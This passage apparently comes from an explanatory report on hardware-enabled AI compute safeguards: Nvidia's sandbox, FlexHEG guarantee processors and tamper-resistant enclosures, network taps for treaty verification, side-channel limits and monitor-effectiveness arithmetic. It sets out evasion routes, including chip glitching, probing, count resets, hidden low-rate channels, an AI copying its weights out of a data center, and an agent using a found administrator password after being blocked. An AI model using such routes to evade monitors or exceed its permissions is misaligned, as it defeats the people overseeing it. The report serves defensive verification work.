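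Nvidia has continued to expand both parts. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had introduced Scale-In, which uses BlueField-4 to secure large AI installations. By December, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after widely used open-source software, was hosting OpenShell. Developers can now write extensions that customize an agent's permissions to use models, tools and other systems, so what OpenShell allows will increasingly depend on code from outside Nvidia. This makes the sandbox less dependent on one company, but the watchdog meant to keep working when the sandbox fails still runs on Nvidia's card.

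## FlexHEG: a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Nvidia's Sentry protects a company from its own agents, so the company has good reason to want it to work. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, address a harder case, in which the owner of the chips may want the safeguard to fail. The owner might be an AI developer that has promised a regulator to keep its training runs below a certain size, or a government that has made the same promise to another. The owner can open the servers, swap their parts and take chips to a laboratory, so controlling the routes that software can take is not enough.

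A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set out the idea with two demands. Nobody should have a technically viable way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. And decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worked through the engineering for ARIA, a British government research agency. (Petrie also designed the off-switch that stops a chip without a license.)

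A FlexHEG device has two parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor, a small computer attached to the AI chip, checks what enters and leaves the chip against the agreed rules. The enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor, and detects or resists attempts to open it.

### What an owner can do to a chip

Secure Boot, a common protection, makes a device run only firmware signed by its manufacturer. An attacker with physical access to the chip can replace the firmware, then disturb the chip's voltage exactly when it checks the signature. If the chip has no defense against such glitches, it can accept an invalid signature. Owners might also read secret keys from a chip's wires with microscopic probes or lasers, reset a counter inside it, or secretly join two clusters they have declared separate. They could divert some chips from the supply chain before anyone attaches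 a guarantee processor.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the owner minds getting caught. A company that breaks a domestic rule usually does, and the risk of whistleblowers limits how many employees it can involve. Petrie and Aarne give Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known examples. A government that secretly breaks a treaty also wants to stay undetected, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. An enclosure that reveals tampering may be enough against both, provided that inspectors check it. A government that has openly abandoned the treaty won't care about a broken seal, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could reach the guarantee processor.

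### Where the guarantee processor sits

Petrie and Aarne's more robust design puts an enforcement point, which they call an interlock, on the path that data and instructions take into the AI chip. If this is the only path, the guarantee processor can record or block everything that enters, and nobody has to trust the chip's internal design.

The guarantee processor would be most secure inside the AI chip, where an attacker would probably need equipment such as a focused ion beam to change the signals. But putting it there requires the chip maker's help and takes several years. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest starting with the network interface controller (NIC), the adapter that links AI chips to the rest of the cluster. Other companies can make NICs, and Amazon already uses its own as a security boundary between customers.

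Data can also reach a chip by routes other than a NIC, though. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, the GPUs exchange data directly over NVLink, and a separate front-end network links the servers to the internet and to stored data. Deleting the NIC from the graph leaves both routes open, so an owner could train a model on all 72 GPUs without sending traffic between them through a NIC. As with Guillotine, a designer could treat all the GPUs as one system, here by sealing the rack and putting an interlock on every cable that leaves it.

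The interlock should also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. Otherwise the owner could tap a cable and feed the data to chips that have no guarantee processor. Each guarantee processor picks a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key, itself encrypted, to the devices on an approved list. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations. For all the NVLink traffic of an Nvidia H100, this comes to:

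> 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3.4%

So the work would take computing power equal to about 3 percent of the H100's, or about 0.5 percent for the slower link toward the wider network. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead further.

### One rule, from installation to enforcement

Suppose several governments agree to cap the training of any model at 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so a single chip would need about 1,600 years to reach the cap. Counting each chip's operations separately therefore wouldn't show whether a model had exceeded it. The guarantee processor has to work out how much computing, across all chips, went into the data its own chip is using.

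The governments sign the rule, and each guarantee processor checks their signatures before installing it. At the start of a training run, the operator switches every chip off for long enough to erase its working memory. When the chips come back on, each interlock gives itself a new session number and opens a log with its own count at zero. It adds its chip's operations to that count, and puts a copy of the whole log in front of any data it sends to another chip. The receiving interlock merges the two logs by keeping the higher count for each session *s*:

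> new count(*s*) = max(own count(*s*), received count(*s*))

The total for a piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log. Here is an example with two chips:

| Event | Log on chip A | Log on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

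Chip A now has the correct total, 3,000. With a single running total, it would have added the 3,000 operations that B reported to its own 2,000 and counted some of the work twice.

For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider small next to the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange. But a NIC that carries 100 gigabytes a second needs 0.3 milliseconds to send the log, which could badly slow a workload made of many small messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarize the counts for whole groups of chips.

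When the total reaches 10²⁶, the interlock stops passing data and the run halts. If the developer finishes below the cap, the guarantee processor signs a certificate with the log, which the developer can show to an inspector without revealing how the model works.

A developer might try to get around the cap by saving the half-trained model, starting a new run with the counts at zero, and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected the data and signed its hash. Alternatively, it could accept only data whose hash an auditor had recorded at least three months earlier. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would then take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting alone. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits, which gives 30 months.)

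All of this assumes that the interlock can count its own chip's operations. It could read counters inside the chip, examine the programs sent to the chip, or estimate the count from the chip's power use. The first two methods require some trust in the chip, and the third is approximate.

The guarantee processor could also recompute a random sample of the work that the developer declares. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 main processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. If it checked one block of work in 192, and the developer had falsified 1,000 blocks, the chance of missing all of them would be:

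> (1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

But a developer who wants to appear to stay under a cap has more reason to hide work than to falsify its results. Recomputing the declared blocks wouldn't reveal undeclared ones, so the guarantee processor would still need evidence from the chip's memory, power use or timing.

### Who may change the rule

A fixed cap would soon be out of date, so the guarantee processor has to accept new rules. Petrie and Aarne propose that it install an update only with valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties. If *k* is five and *n* is seven, an attacker needs five keys to remove the cap, and any three parties can block an update by not signing it. In general, *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block an update, including one that repairs a security flaw. The threshold could vary with the kind of update. A small change to the cap might need four signatures, and new software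 for the whole device might need six.

A malicious update could bypass the safeguard without altering the hardware. The interlock would still be on the only path and the enclosure would be intact, but the cap might be a thousand times higher. An update can also change who signs future updates. Five parties could agree to lower the signing threshold to one, after which a single stolen key would be enough to rewrite everything. An attacker who can glitch the signature check doesn't need any keys, so the update process also depends on the enclosure for its security.

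Owners could also keep a lenient rule by refusing to install a stricter one. To prevent this, the parties could issue expiring licenses, like those for Petrie's off-switch, that also specify the oldest version of the rules a chip may run. With three-month licenses, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering more frequent licenses through a data diode, which could send them into an offline network without letting any data out. The guarantee processor must also block any return to older rules, because their signatures are still valid.

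### How an enclosure detects an intruder

One kind of enclosure has a fine conductor running back and forth through its walls. Drilling through a wall changes the conductor's electrical properties, and a sensor inside detects the change. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual temperatures or a change in how radio waves travel through the box. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power.

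The enclosure can then erase its keys or destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that apply a damaging voltage to the chip, and nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy it. The 2024 memo suggests a circuit that keeps the nanothermite from igniting only as long as the circuit has power. This design fails closed, so a dead battery would destroy a working chip. An owner of 100,000 chips would also lose about 100 a year to false alarms if each sensor system gave one every 1,000 years.

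A third approach uses a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key by measuring tiny variations in a piece of hardware. If that hardware is the enclosure wall, cutting the wall changes the measurements and destroys the key, without the need for a battery. But deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks. If the key protects the chip's firmware, the owner could also get around that protection by obtaining one copy of the firmware from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer and loading it onto every chip.

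AI chips are harder to seal than the small security modules for which engineers developed these methods. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure, or the wall has to conduct heat very well. The chips also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware caused most of the unexpected ones. If Meta had sealed those chips in boxes of 72, each box would have had about two interruptions in that time. Many wouldn't have required opening the box, but the others would have given the owner an excuse to do so. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a box can stay closed after a few failures.

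### Physical protection in 2026

Petrie and Aarne wrote that four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. They still thought governments could probably defeat the best available enclosures, and that the cost of doing so for each additional chip was hard to estimate. That cost matters because a government may need to unlock thousands of chips to train a large model.

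Many data centers already have a weaker protection, confidential computing. The processor encrypts a program's data in memory and uses attestation to show which software it is running. A developer could use this to give auditors credible records of a training run, and Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on such records. But confidential computing can't enforce a cap, because the developer can run other software without the checks. In 2025 researchers also published physical attacks that broke the protections of existing confidential-computing hardware, as TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports.

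In November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR, a family of chips with built-in physical protection. Most high-performance chips are mounted face down, which leaves their silicon back exposed. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker who thins the back can watch the transistors switch, or cause errors with a laser, without touching any protective mesh on the front. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, over the entire back. The chip won't start if someone attacks or removes this sensor layer.

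Versal TR chips contain reprogrammable circuits and are meant for defense systems, networks and industrial equipment, not for training large AI models. Petrie and Aarne suggest reprogrammable circuits for the guarantee processor, so one of these chips might work well in that role, but it wouldn't protect the AI chip next to it or the wires between them. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so independent laboratories can't test AMD's claims before then. AMD states that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and that the protection covers only specified attacks.

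AMD is even more cautious about its other products. Its *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, a September 2026 bulletin about an older family of chips, places this kind of access to the silicon outside the chips' threat model. It advises customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures. According to TechRadar, AMD also said that month that a new physical attack on its servers was outside the threat model and that the company did not plan to release mitigations. FlexHEG needs protection against this kind of attack.

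### Backdoors, key holders and chips already sold

A device that monitors all data entering and leaving an AI chip would be an excellent place to hide a backdoor. To address this risk, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that other parties can study it and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. If a manufacturer had altered 1 percent of the chips, scanning 300 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming the scan could detect the change. Random scanning works well against large-scale cheating but much less well against a spy, who might need only one altered chip in the right location.

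The FlexHEG proposal also suggests using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. This would prevent a single bad processor from approving a forbidden run, but the proposal acknowledges that adding suppliers may also give a saboteur more chances to interfere with the chip.

The parties who hold the keys could also abuse them, for instance by imposing a cap so low that a rival's chips become useless. Requiring several signatures doesn't protect a country that the others have agreed to act against. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a permanent fallback, a set of rules that slows the chips somewhat and that no update can remove, so owners would always keep part of their computing power. However, nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation. It is also hard to choose how much the fallback should slow the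 chips, because a generous fallback leaves the parties little power to enforce later rules, while a very strict one barely protects owners.

Chips already in use are a more practical difficulty. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to build the device into its leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their value for frontier AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when their report appeared, the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

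They reply that developers could add hardware to existing chips or update their firmware, perhaps within two to four years if integration is easy. Both methods give up some security, because an owner can more easily separate an added device from the chip it monitors, and new firmware has to rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

### What exists, and what the law asks for

The hope in the 2024 memo was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned only one existing FlexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use. Many of the parts existed separately, including sealed security modules, open-source security processors and NICs that encrypt data at 800 gigabits a second. Petrie and Aarne proposed a $10 million to $100 million effort to combine them. Their estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years,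 not including the work of integrating everything with modern AI chips.

The US Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips that leave the country. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December 2026, Bloomberg's Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

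The act wouldn't require a guarantee processor or a sealed enclosure. Eastland says it would require location tracking or inventory monitoring to keep exported chips from reaching countries such as China. A 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's site would have accepted software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including regular audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the bill's options as inspections, written assurances from companies and location signals. Location signals, the strictest option, would help the US government find a smuggled chip but wouldn't limit what anyone computes with it.

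## Network taps on data-centre cables

FlexHEG's sealed enclosures would take years to introduce and might not keep out a determined government. In 2026 several researchers proposed leaving the AI chips as they are and instead monitoring the cables with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading, and telephone companies use them for lawful interception. In an AI data center, taps would help hold the owner to an agreement, such as a treaty under which the United States and China run only models on an approved list.

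Cankaya describes the whole scheme in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), a paper published at Oxford, presents a design for the tap and estimates how much could leak past it. Cankaya led both projects, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

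A tap lets all traffic through, whereas a watchdog blocks traffic in real time. The tap creates a record that the owner can't change later, and it is non-bypassable if no data can leave without being recorded.

### From a request to a verdict

The scheme assumes two parties who distrust each other. The owner of the cluster wants to keep its models and its customers' data secret. The verifier, which in a treaty would act for the other side, wants evidence that the owner can't forge. Here is what happens to one customer's request:

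1. **Capture.** The request reaches the data center over an optical fiber. After the data center has decrypted it, it passes through a gateway on its way to the GPUs, and the answer leaves through the same gateway.
2. **Cleaning.** The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's header that a sender could choose freely, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. This removes places where the owner could hide a signal.
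3. **Commitment.** The gateway computes a hash of each group of messages and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner stores the messages themselves.
4. **Sampling.** Days or years later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the messages behind them.
5. **Re-computation.** Computers in an isolated facility hash those messages again, run the declared model on the same input, and check that it gives the same answer. Other software then judges whether the agreement allowed that use.

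The hash commits the owner to one version of each message. If the owner later alters a stored message, its hash no longer matches the one the verifier holds, and the owner fails the check. The owner also fails if a message is missing.

A hash can still reveal a very short message, because the verifier can hash every likely message and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could compute 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token of an answer, that is enough to try every sequence of nearly seven tokens:

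> log(5.2 × 10²⁰) ÷ log(1,000) ≈ 6.9

They therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

The owner also needs to know that the verifier's hashing device sends only hashes. An optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibers so that light divides between them, gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends, which the owner compares with hashes it computes itself. The owner's equipment also re-times the signal before it leaves, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that the owner hasn't changed its contents. If the gateway needs random numbers, each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither party controls the result.

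The only components that both parties have to trust are therefore the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which they can examine in a laboratory. Each party still needs processors that it trusts, but neither has to trust the other's. Cankaya considers this essential because arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

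### Simple taps, complicated judgement

A tap needs very little computing power. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and assume that each token leaves in a message of 200 bytes:

> 100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second = 320 gigabits per second

Twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit could process about 410 gigabits per second while taking up 13 percent of a reprogrammable chip that costs around $4,000. Storing a year of messages would require about 1,260 petabytes, or €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Packaging the messages better could considerably reduce the storage needed.

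Cankaya wants the tap to have fixed logic that nobody can reprogram and to ignore what the messages mean. It can't tell a chat from a file transfer, but it gives an attacker very little to exploit. The difficult work happens in the isolated facility, which can run any software the parties agree on. The parties can also re-examine old records with newer software, so a cheater has to evade future software as well as current software.

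The facility would contain at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each party and one by a third party. Challenges enter over a one-way link. Each set checks the evidence independently, and the facility releases a result only if all the sets agree. Re-running a large model needs powerful GPUs, which are hard to make secure, so a small trusted computer gives an ordinary GPU the input but not the answer the owner has claimed. A compromised GPU then can't pass the check by repeating that answer.

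Random sampling, which FlexHEG would also use, keeps re-computation manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect 0.1 percent false records with 96 percent confidence, however large the data center is. But rarer cheating is harder to detect, even when there is a lot of it. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs would handle about 17 billion requests a day. If one request in 100,000 were forbidden, there would be 170,000 forbidden requests a day, and 3,200 checks would have only a 3 percent chance of finding any. If repeated every day, the checks would find the first one after about a month on average, and almost certainly within a year.

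No one appears to have built the complete tap. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python, a slow programming language, at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. They give no error rates, so it is unknown how often a real tap would miss a message or compute a wrong hash. They note that other researchers have built devices that clean message headers at 100 gigabits per second. The most advanced of these is a reprogrammed network switch, and they note that nobody has built one with fixed circuits, which a treaty would probably need. The Oxford paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

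### Keeping data from going around the taps

Cankaya and colleagues state that their design assumes data can leave only through the gateway. Tapping every official cable isn't enough if the owner can hide a transmitter in a server or send signals through something other than a data cable. The verifier can't take the assumption for granted, because the owner controls the building and may have bought the servers from a manufacturer that cooperates with them.

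MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes several layers of protection. Guards and cameras would control who enters the building. A sheet-metal enclosure would surround each group of eight racks, with filters on its power cables. Gaps and vibration-absorbing mounts would separate the racks from each other and from the floor. Inside, the verifier would generate noise to drown out hidden signals and install sensors to detect them. Where an official fiber leaves the enclosure, the verifier's equipment would convert the light into an electrical signal and back, so that only the intended data gets through. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, X-ray some components and take others apart.

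Enclosures and noise work together because of the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a result from information theory:

> *C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the most data a channel can carry per second, *B* is the width of its frequency band, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. An enclosure reduces *S*, and a noise generator increases *N*. To keep a band 1 gigahertz wide below 1 kilobit per second, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some high-security enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion. An enclosure for AI racks would be less effective because it needs openings for air, power and cables, so MIRI also relies on noise.

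MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent of their value. This doesn't include guards or inspections. Taking apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of hardware. The estimates come from a three-week study of published research, and MIRI expects governments would want to build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on the design. It also asks critics to look for channels it has overlooked, since one missing channel could undermine all the other defenses.

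### Non-bypassability as a rate

Even with all these defenses, MIRI doesn't expect to stop every hidden signal. It would tolerate a few kilobits per second, because stopping the last few bits would cost far more. By the strict definition, the taps would then be bypassable, since deleting them from the graph leaves some path from the cluster to the outside. But the definition can allow for paths that carry very little:

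> A tap is non-bypassable up to a rate *R* if the paths from the cluster to the outside that avoid the tap can together carry at most *R* bits per second.

Setting *R* to zero gives the original definition. For any other value, a secret of *m* bits needs at least *m*/*R* seconds to get out by those paths. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte in total, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 kilobits and 10 megabits per second, that much data would take:

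> 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 8 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 25 years
>
> 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 8 × 10⁵ seconds ≈ 9 days

At the lower rate, the model would be obsolete long before the copy was complete. At the higher rate, the owner could steal it between two monthly inspections. The same division shows which other secrets a low rate protects:

| What leaves | Size in bits | Time at 10 kilobits per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
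|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | 0.03 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| A page of text | 24,000 | 2.4 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| A one-megabyte document | 8 million | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters | 560 billion | 1.8 years | 16 hours |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 25 years | 9 days |

A limit of 10 kilobits per second offers practically no protection for passwords, encryption keys, map coordinates or the answer to a yes-or-no question. It also does little to restrict longer text. One token from a typical vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so the limit would allow nearly 600 tokens a second, or 50 million a day. A secret AI system inside the cluster could therefore send out plans or code as fast as it wrote them.

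Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway alone can't prevent a hidden computation from sending out a small result, which they consider the main remaining risk. The owner could also send instructions in, because the design doesn't limit what a customer's request may contain. The verifier would need further evidence that no hidden computation took place. One method is to compare the work the owner has declared with what the hardware could have done in that time. Another is to fill the machines' memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen parts of it, which shows that nothing else is stored there. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the memory check would interrupt a group of racks for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included their solid-state drives.

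The limit also has to cover the whole building. A data center with 100,000 GPUs, at 72 per rack, would contain about 174 groups of eight racks. If every group leaked 10 kilobits per second to the outside, the total would be 1.74 megabits per second, and a terabyte could leak in 53 days, compared with 25 years from a single group. The verifier needs either a much lower limit for each group or another layer of protection around the building.

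A larger leak runs through the taps themselves. GPUs can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so a check that allows for these differences can't confirm every detail of an answer. Cankaya and colleagues put the unverified part at about 0.1 bits per token. For a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, this adds up to:

> 200,000 × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 megabits per second

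An owner who could use all of that capacity could send out a terabyte in just over two days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and that the owner controls every answer. Still, the rate is 4,000 times the 10 kilobits per second in the example, so spending heavily on enclosures would achieve little unless the re-computation could reproduce answers exactly.

The isolated facility needs an even stricter limit, because verifier-controlled computers there handle the owner's model weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could, for example, signal one bit by causing a fault, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to accept before investigating. The facility may be as small as three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data center.

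### Reproducing the owner's work

Exact re-computation requires the owner to record the type of chip, the model's weights, how the chips divided the work, the software versions, and how many requests the model processed together. Cankaya says only the last of these changes while a model runs, so the records would be short. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results every time, reportedly with little loss of speed. Cankaya has also written a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding for a small model, though it is too slow for routine use.

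A critic could reply that one unpredictable component is enough to spoil the result, and that every software update could introduce one. Honest owners would also have to bear the cost of avoiding this, which would give them a reason to move work to unmonitored computers. These concerns are more serious for training than for answering requests. A training run can spread over a whole cluster, so the verifier would have to treat the cluster as one unit or tap its internal links, which carry far more data. A treaty could reasonably start by monitoring only how the parties use finished models.

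Cryptography might eventually make the isolated facility unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner could show that a model had produced a certain answer without revealing the model or the data. These proofs are currently slow to produce. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, one GPU took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. But 100 GPUs could still prove a sample of about 11,000 runs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the work was forbidden. However, the proofs use whole numbers, while GPUs round fractions, so they don't yet solve the problem of exact reproduction.

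### Data centers that nobody declared

A tap can't monitor a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. Barnett, writing about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points to smuggled chips and to military sites that governments may refuse to open. Even a government that had honestly declared all its chips would have to convince its rivals that it had done so.

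Barnett replies that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, and that very few factories make the most advanced chips. Governments could track new chips fairly easily if they started soon, but chips already sold are harder to find. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This would be much harder to cheat, but it would give up all the benefits of running the models.

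### Finding out too late

The limit on hidden channels doesn't slow traffic through the official, tapped cables. At 320 gigabits per second, a terabyte of weights could leave through them in 25 seconds. The tap would record the hashes but wouldn't block the data. Discovering later that a dangerous model has escaped can't undo the damage because, as Barnett argues, nobody may be able to prove that every copy is gone.

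Cankaya's answer is deterrence: cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. The owner has to stay hidden every time, because getting caught once is enough. This is a good argument about governments that value an agreement and fear losing it.

But deterrence works only if the verifier can tell cheating from an accident. A check can also fail because of a hardware error or a mistake in the software that judges the records. If one check in 10,000 failed by accident, 3,200 checks a day would cause a false alarm about every three days. A cheater could then dismiss a real violation as another malfunction, and a verifier who treated every alarm as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya calls for tests to find out what typically causes false alarms and for an agreed procedure for investigating them, but does not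 specify the procedure.

Deterrence also assumes that the cheater is a government or a company. An AI trying to copy itself out of the data center might need to succeed only once, and might not care if someone found the evidence a month later. To stop such an AI, the owner would need something that can block a transfer as well as record it.

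## Does a more powerful monitor help?

A safeguard can block a transfer for being harmful only if it, or whatever controls it, recognizes the harm. More computing power can improve recognition, but how much that helps depends on what else can go wrong.

### Three quantities

A safeguard's success depends on three quantities:

- *m* is the share of harmful actions that reach the checkpoint.
- *d* is the chance that the monitor recognizes a harmful action that reaches it.
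- *e* is the chance that a stop order takes effect in time.

> share of harmful actions stopped = *m* × *d* × *e*

Each quantity counts only the actions left over from the step before, so multiplying them gives the exact share.

Computing power mainly raises *d*. Non-bypassability affects *m* and *e*, because an agent with another route can avoid the checkpoint or carry on after a stop order. A monitor that skips some traffic also lowers *m*, as with the card that inspects only the first message of each connection. Tamper-proofing protects *d* and *e*, since an agent that can rewrite the rules can make the monitor approve everything or ignore its orders.

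In this example with invented numbers, every stop order works. A strong monitor recognizes 99 percent of the harmful actions that reach it, but 40 percent of all harmful actions take a route it doesn't cover. A weak monitor recognizes 70 percent, but it covers the only route.

> strong monitor with a gap: 0.6 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 59%
>
> weak monitor without a gap: 1 × 0.7 × 1 = 70%

Making the strong monitor perfect would add 0.6 percentage points. Covering another tenth of the harmful actions would add 9.9.

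These figures apply to a software bug, which doesn't deliberately use the uncovered route. An adversary that knows about the route can send everything through it. The strong monitor then stops almost nothing because its *m* falls toward zero, while the weak monitor still stops 70 percent. MIRI therefore requires network taps to intercept all or almost all of the communication they are meant to check.

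The adversary can also disguise its actions, for example by encrypting a stolen file or labeling it as a backup, which lowers *d* for both monitors. If the weak monitor's *d* fell to 0.1, it would stop only 10 percent of harmful actions, even though nothing could bypass it. A harmful action is stopped only if it reaches the monitor and the monitor detects it, so preventing bypass and improving detection can't replace each other.

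The formula also leaves out repeated attempts. Suppose the agent gets five independent tries and needs only one success. A monitor that stops 70 percent of attempts has about a 17 percent chance of stopping all five (0.7⁵), while one that stops 99 percent has about a 95 percent chance. But if the agent's plan needs five harmful steps and the first alarm shuts it down, the weaker monitor has only about a 0.2 percent chance of missing all five (0.3⁵). In practice, a disguise that works once will probably work again, so attempts are rarely independent and the real figures would be less extreme.

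A high *d* is useful only if the false-alarm rate is low, since a monitor that blocks everything has a *d* of 1. If agents take a million actions a day and ten are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about 10,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.01 percent produces about 100, which a team could investigate. A more powerful monitor could be worth its cost if it reduced false alarms, even if it caught no more harmful actions.

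Developers will tolerate only limited disruption. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would usually consider a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent significant. That threshold might rise to 5 percent if regulations required the safeguard, and to 20 percent if leaders strongly supported it.

### The case for a simple device

A simple device is easier to check. Petrie and Aarne argue that outsiders could audit a guarantee processor much more easily than a complete AI accelerator, because the processor can be smaller and simpler and doesn't need to be as fast. Its maker could also publish the design without giving away trade secrets.

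Simplicity matters even more if two governments have to rely on the same device. This is why Cankaya chose optical splitters over "complex, hard-to-inspect logic" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

Engineers can also put many copies of a small circuit on one chip, as in Petrie's off-switch, but they couldn't fit thousands of copies of a large AI classifier there.

Some limits work without understanding content. A power cut stops every program on a machine, and a rate cap restricts how much data passes through a cable, whatever the data means. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* applies this idea to the links between AI chips. Such a limit uses only the amount and rate of traffic, whereas network taps usually collect and analyze the content. The paper reports experiments in which limited bandwidth distinguished training from inference, the running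 of a finished model.

The likely reason is that chips training a model together have to exchange large updates, while users' questions and the model's answers are small. A narrow enough link could therefore slow training and still let the model answer questions. Developers might respond by inventing training methods that need less communication, so the parties would have to review the cap from time to time.

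An agent can't get past a rate cap by persuasion, but it can still leak a password without exceeding the cap, because a password is small enough to fit within any limit that leaves the service usable.

Ma and Forzani make a related argument for throttling. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, but it could misuse them. Access rules can only grant or refuse each permission, which is awkward when nobody knows whether the agent is dangerous. A throttle avoids that choice, though somebody still has to decide when to use it.

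### The case for a capable monitor

Simple rules miss harm that looks like ordinary work. NVIDIA notes that an agent can complete its assignment and still cross a security boundary. Help Net Security reports that, according to NVIDIA, agents can also stray from a task when they meet a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or undefined instructions.

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a database. The database rejects the agent's password, so the agent searches the company's files, finds an administrator's password and logs in with that. The agent has permission to read those files, and administrators log in every day, so a rule about file sizes or network addresses would allow both steps. The monitor can detect the problem only if it connects the two steps and has information showing that nobody gave the agent that password.

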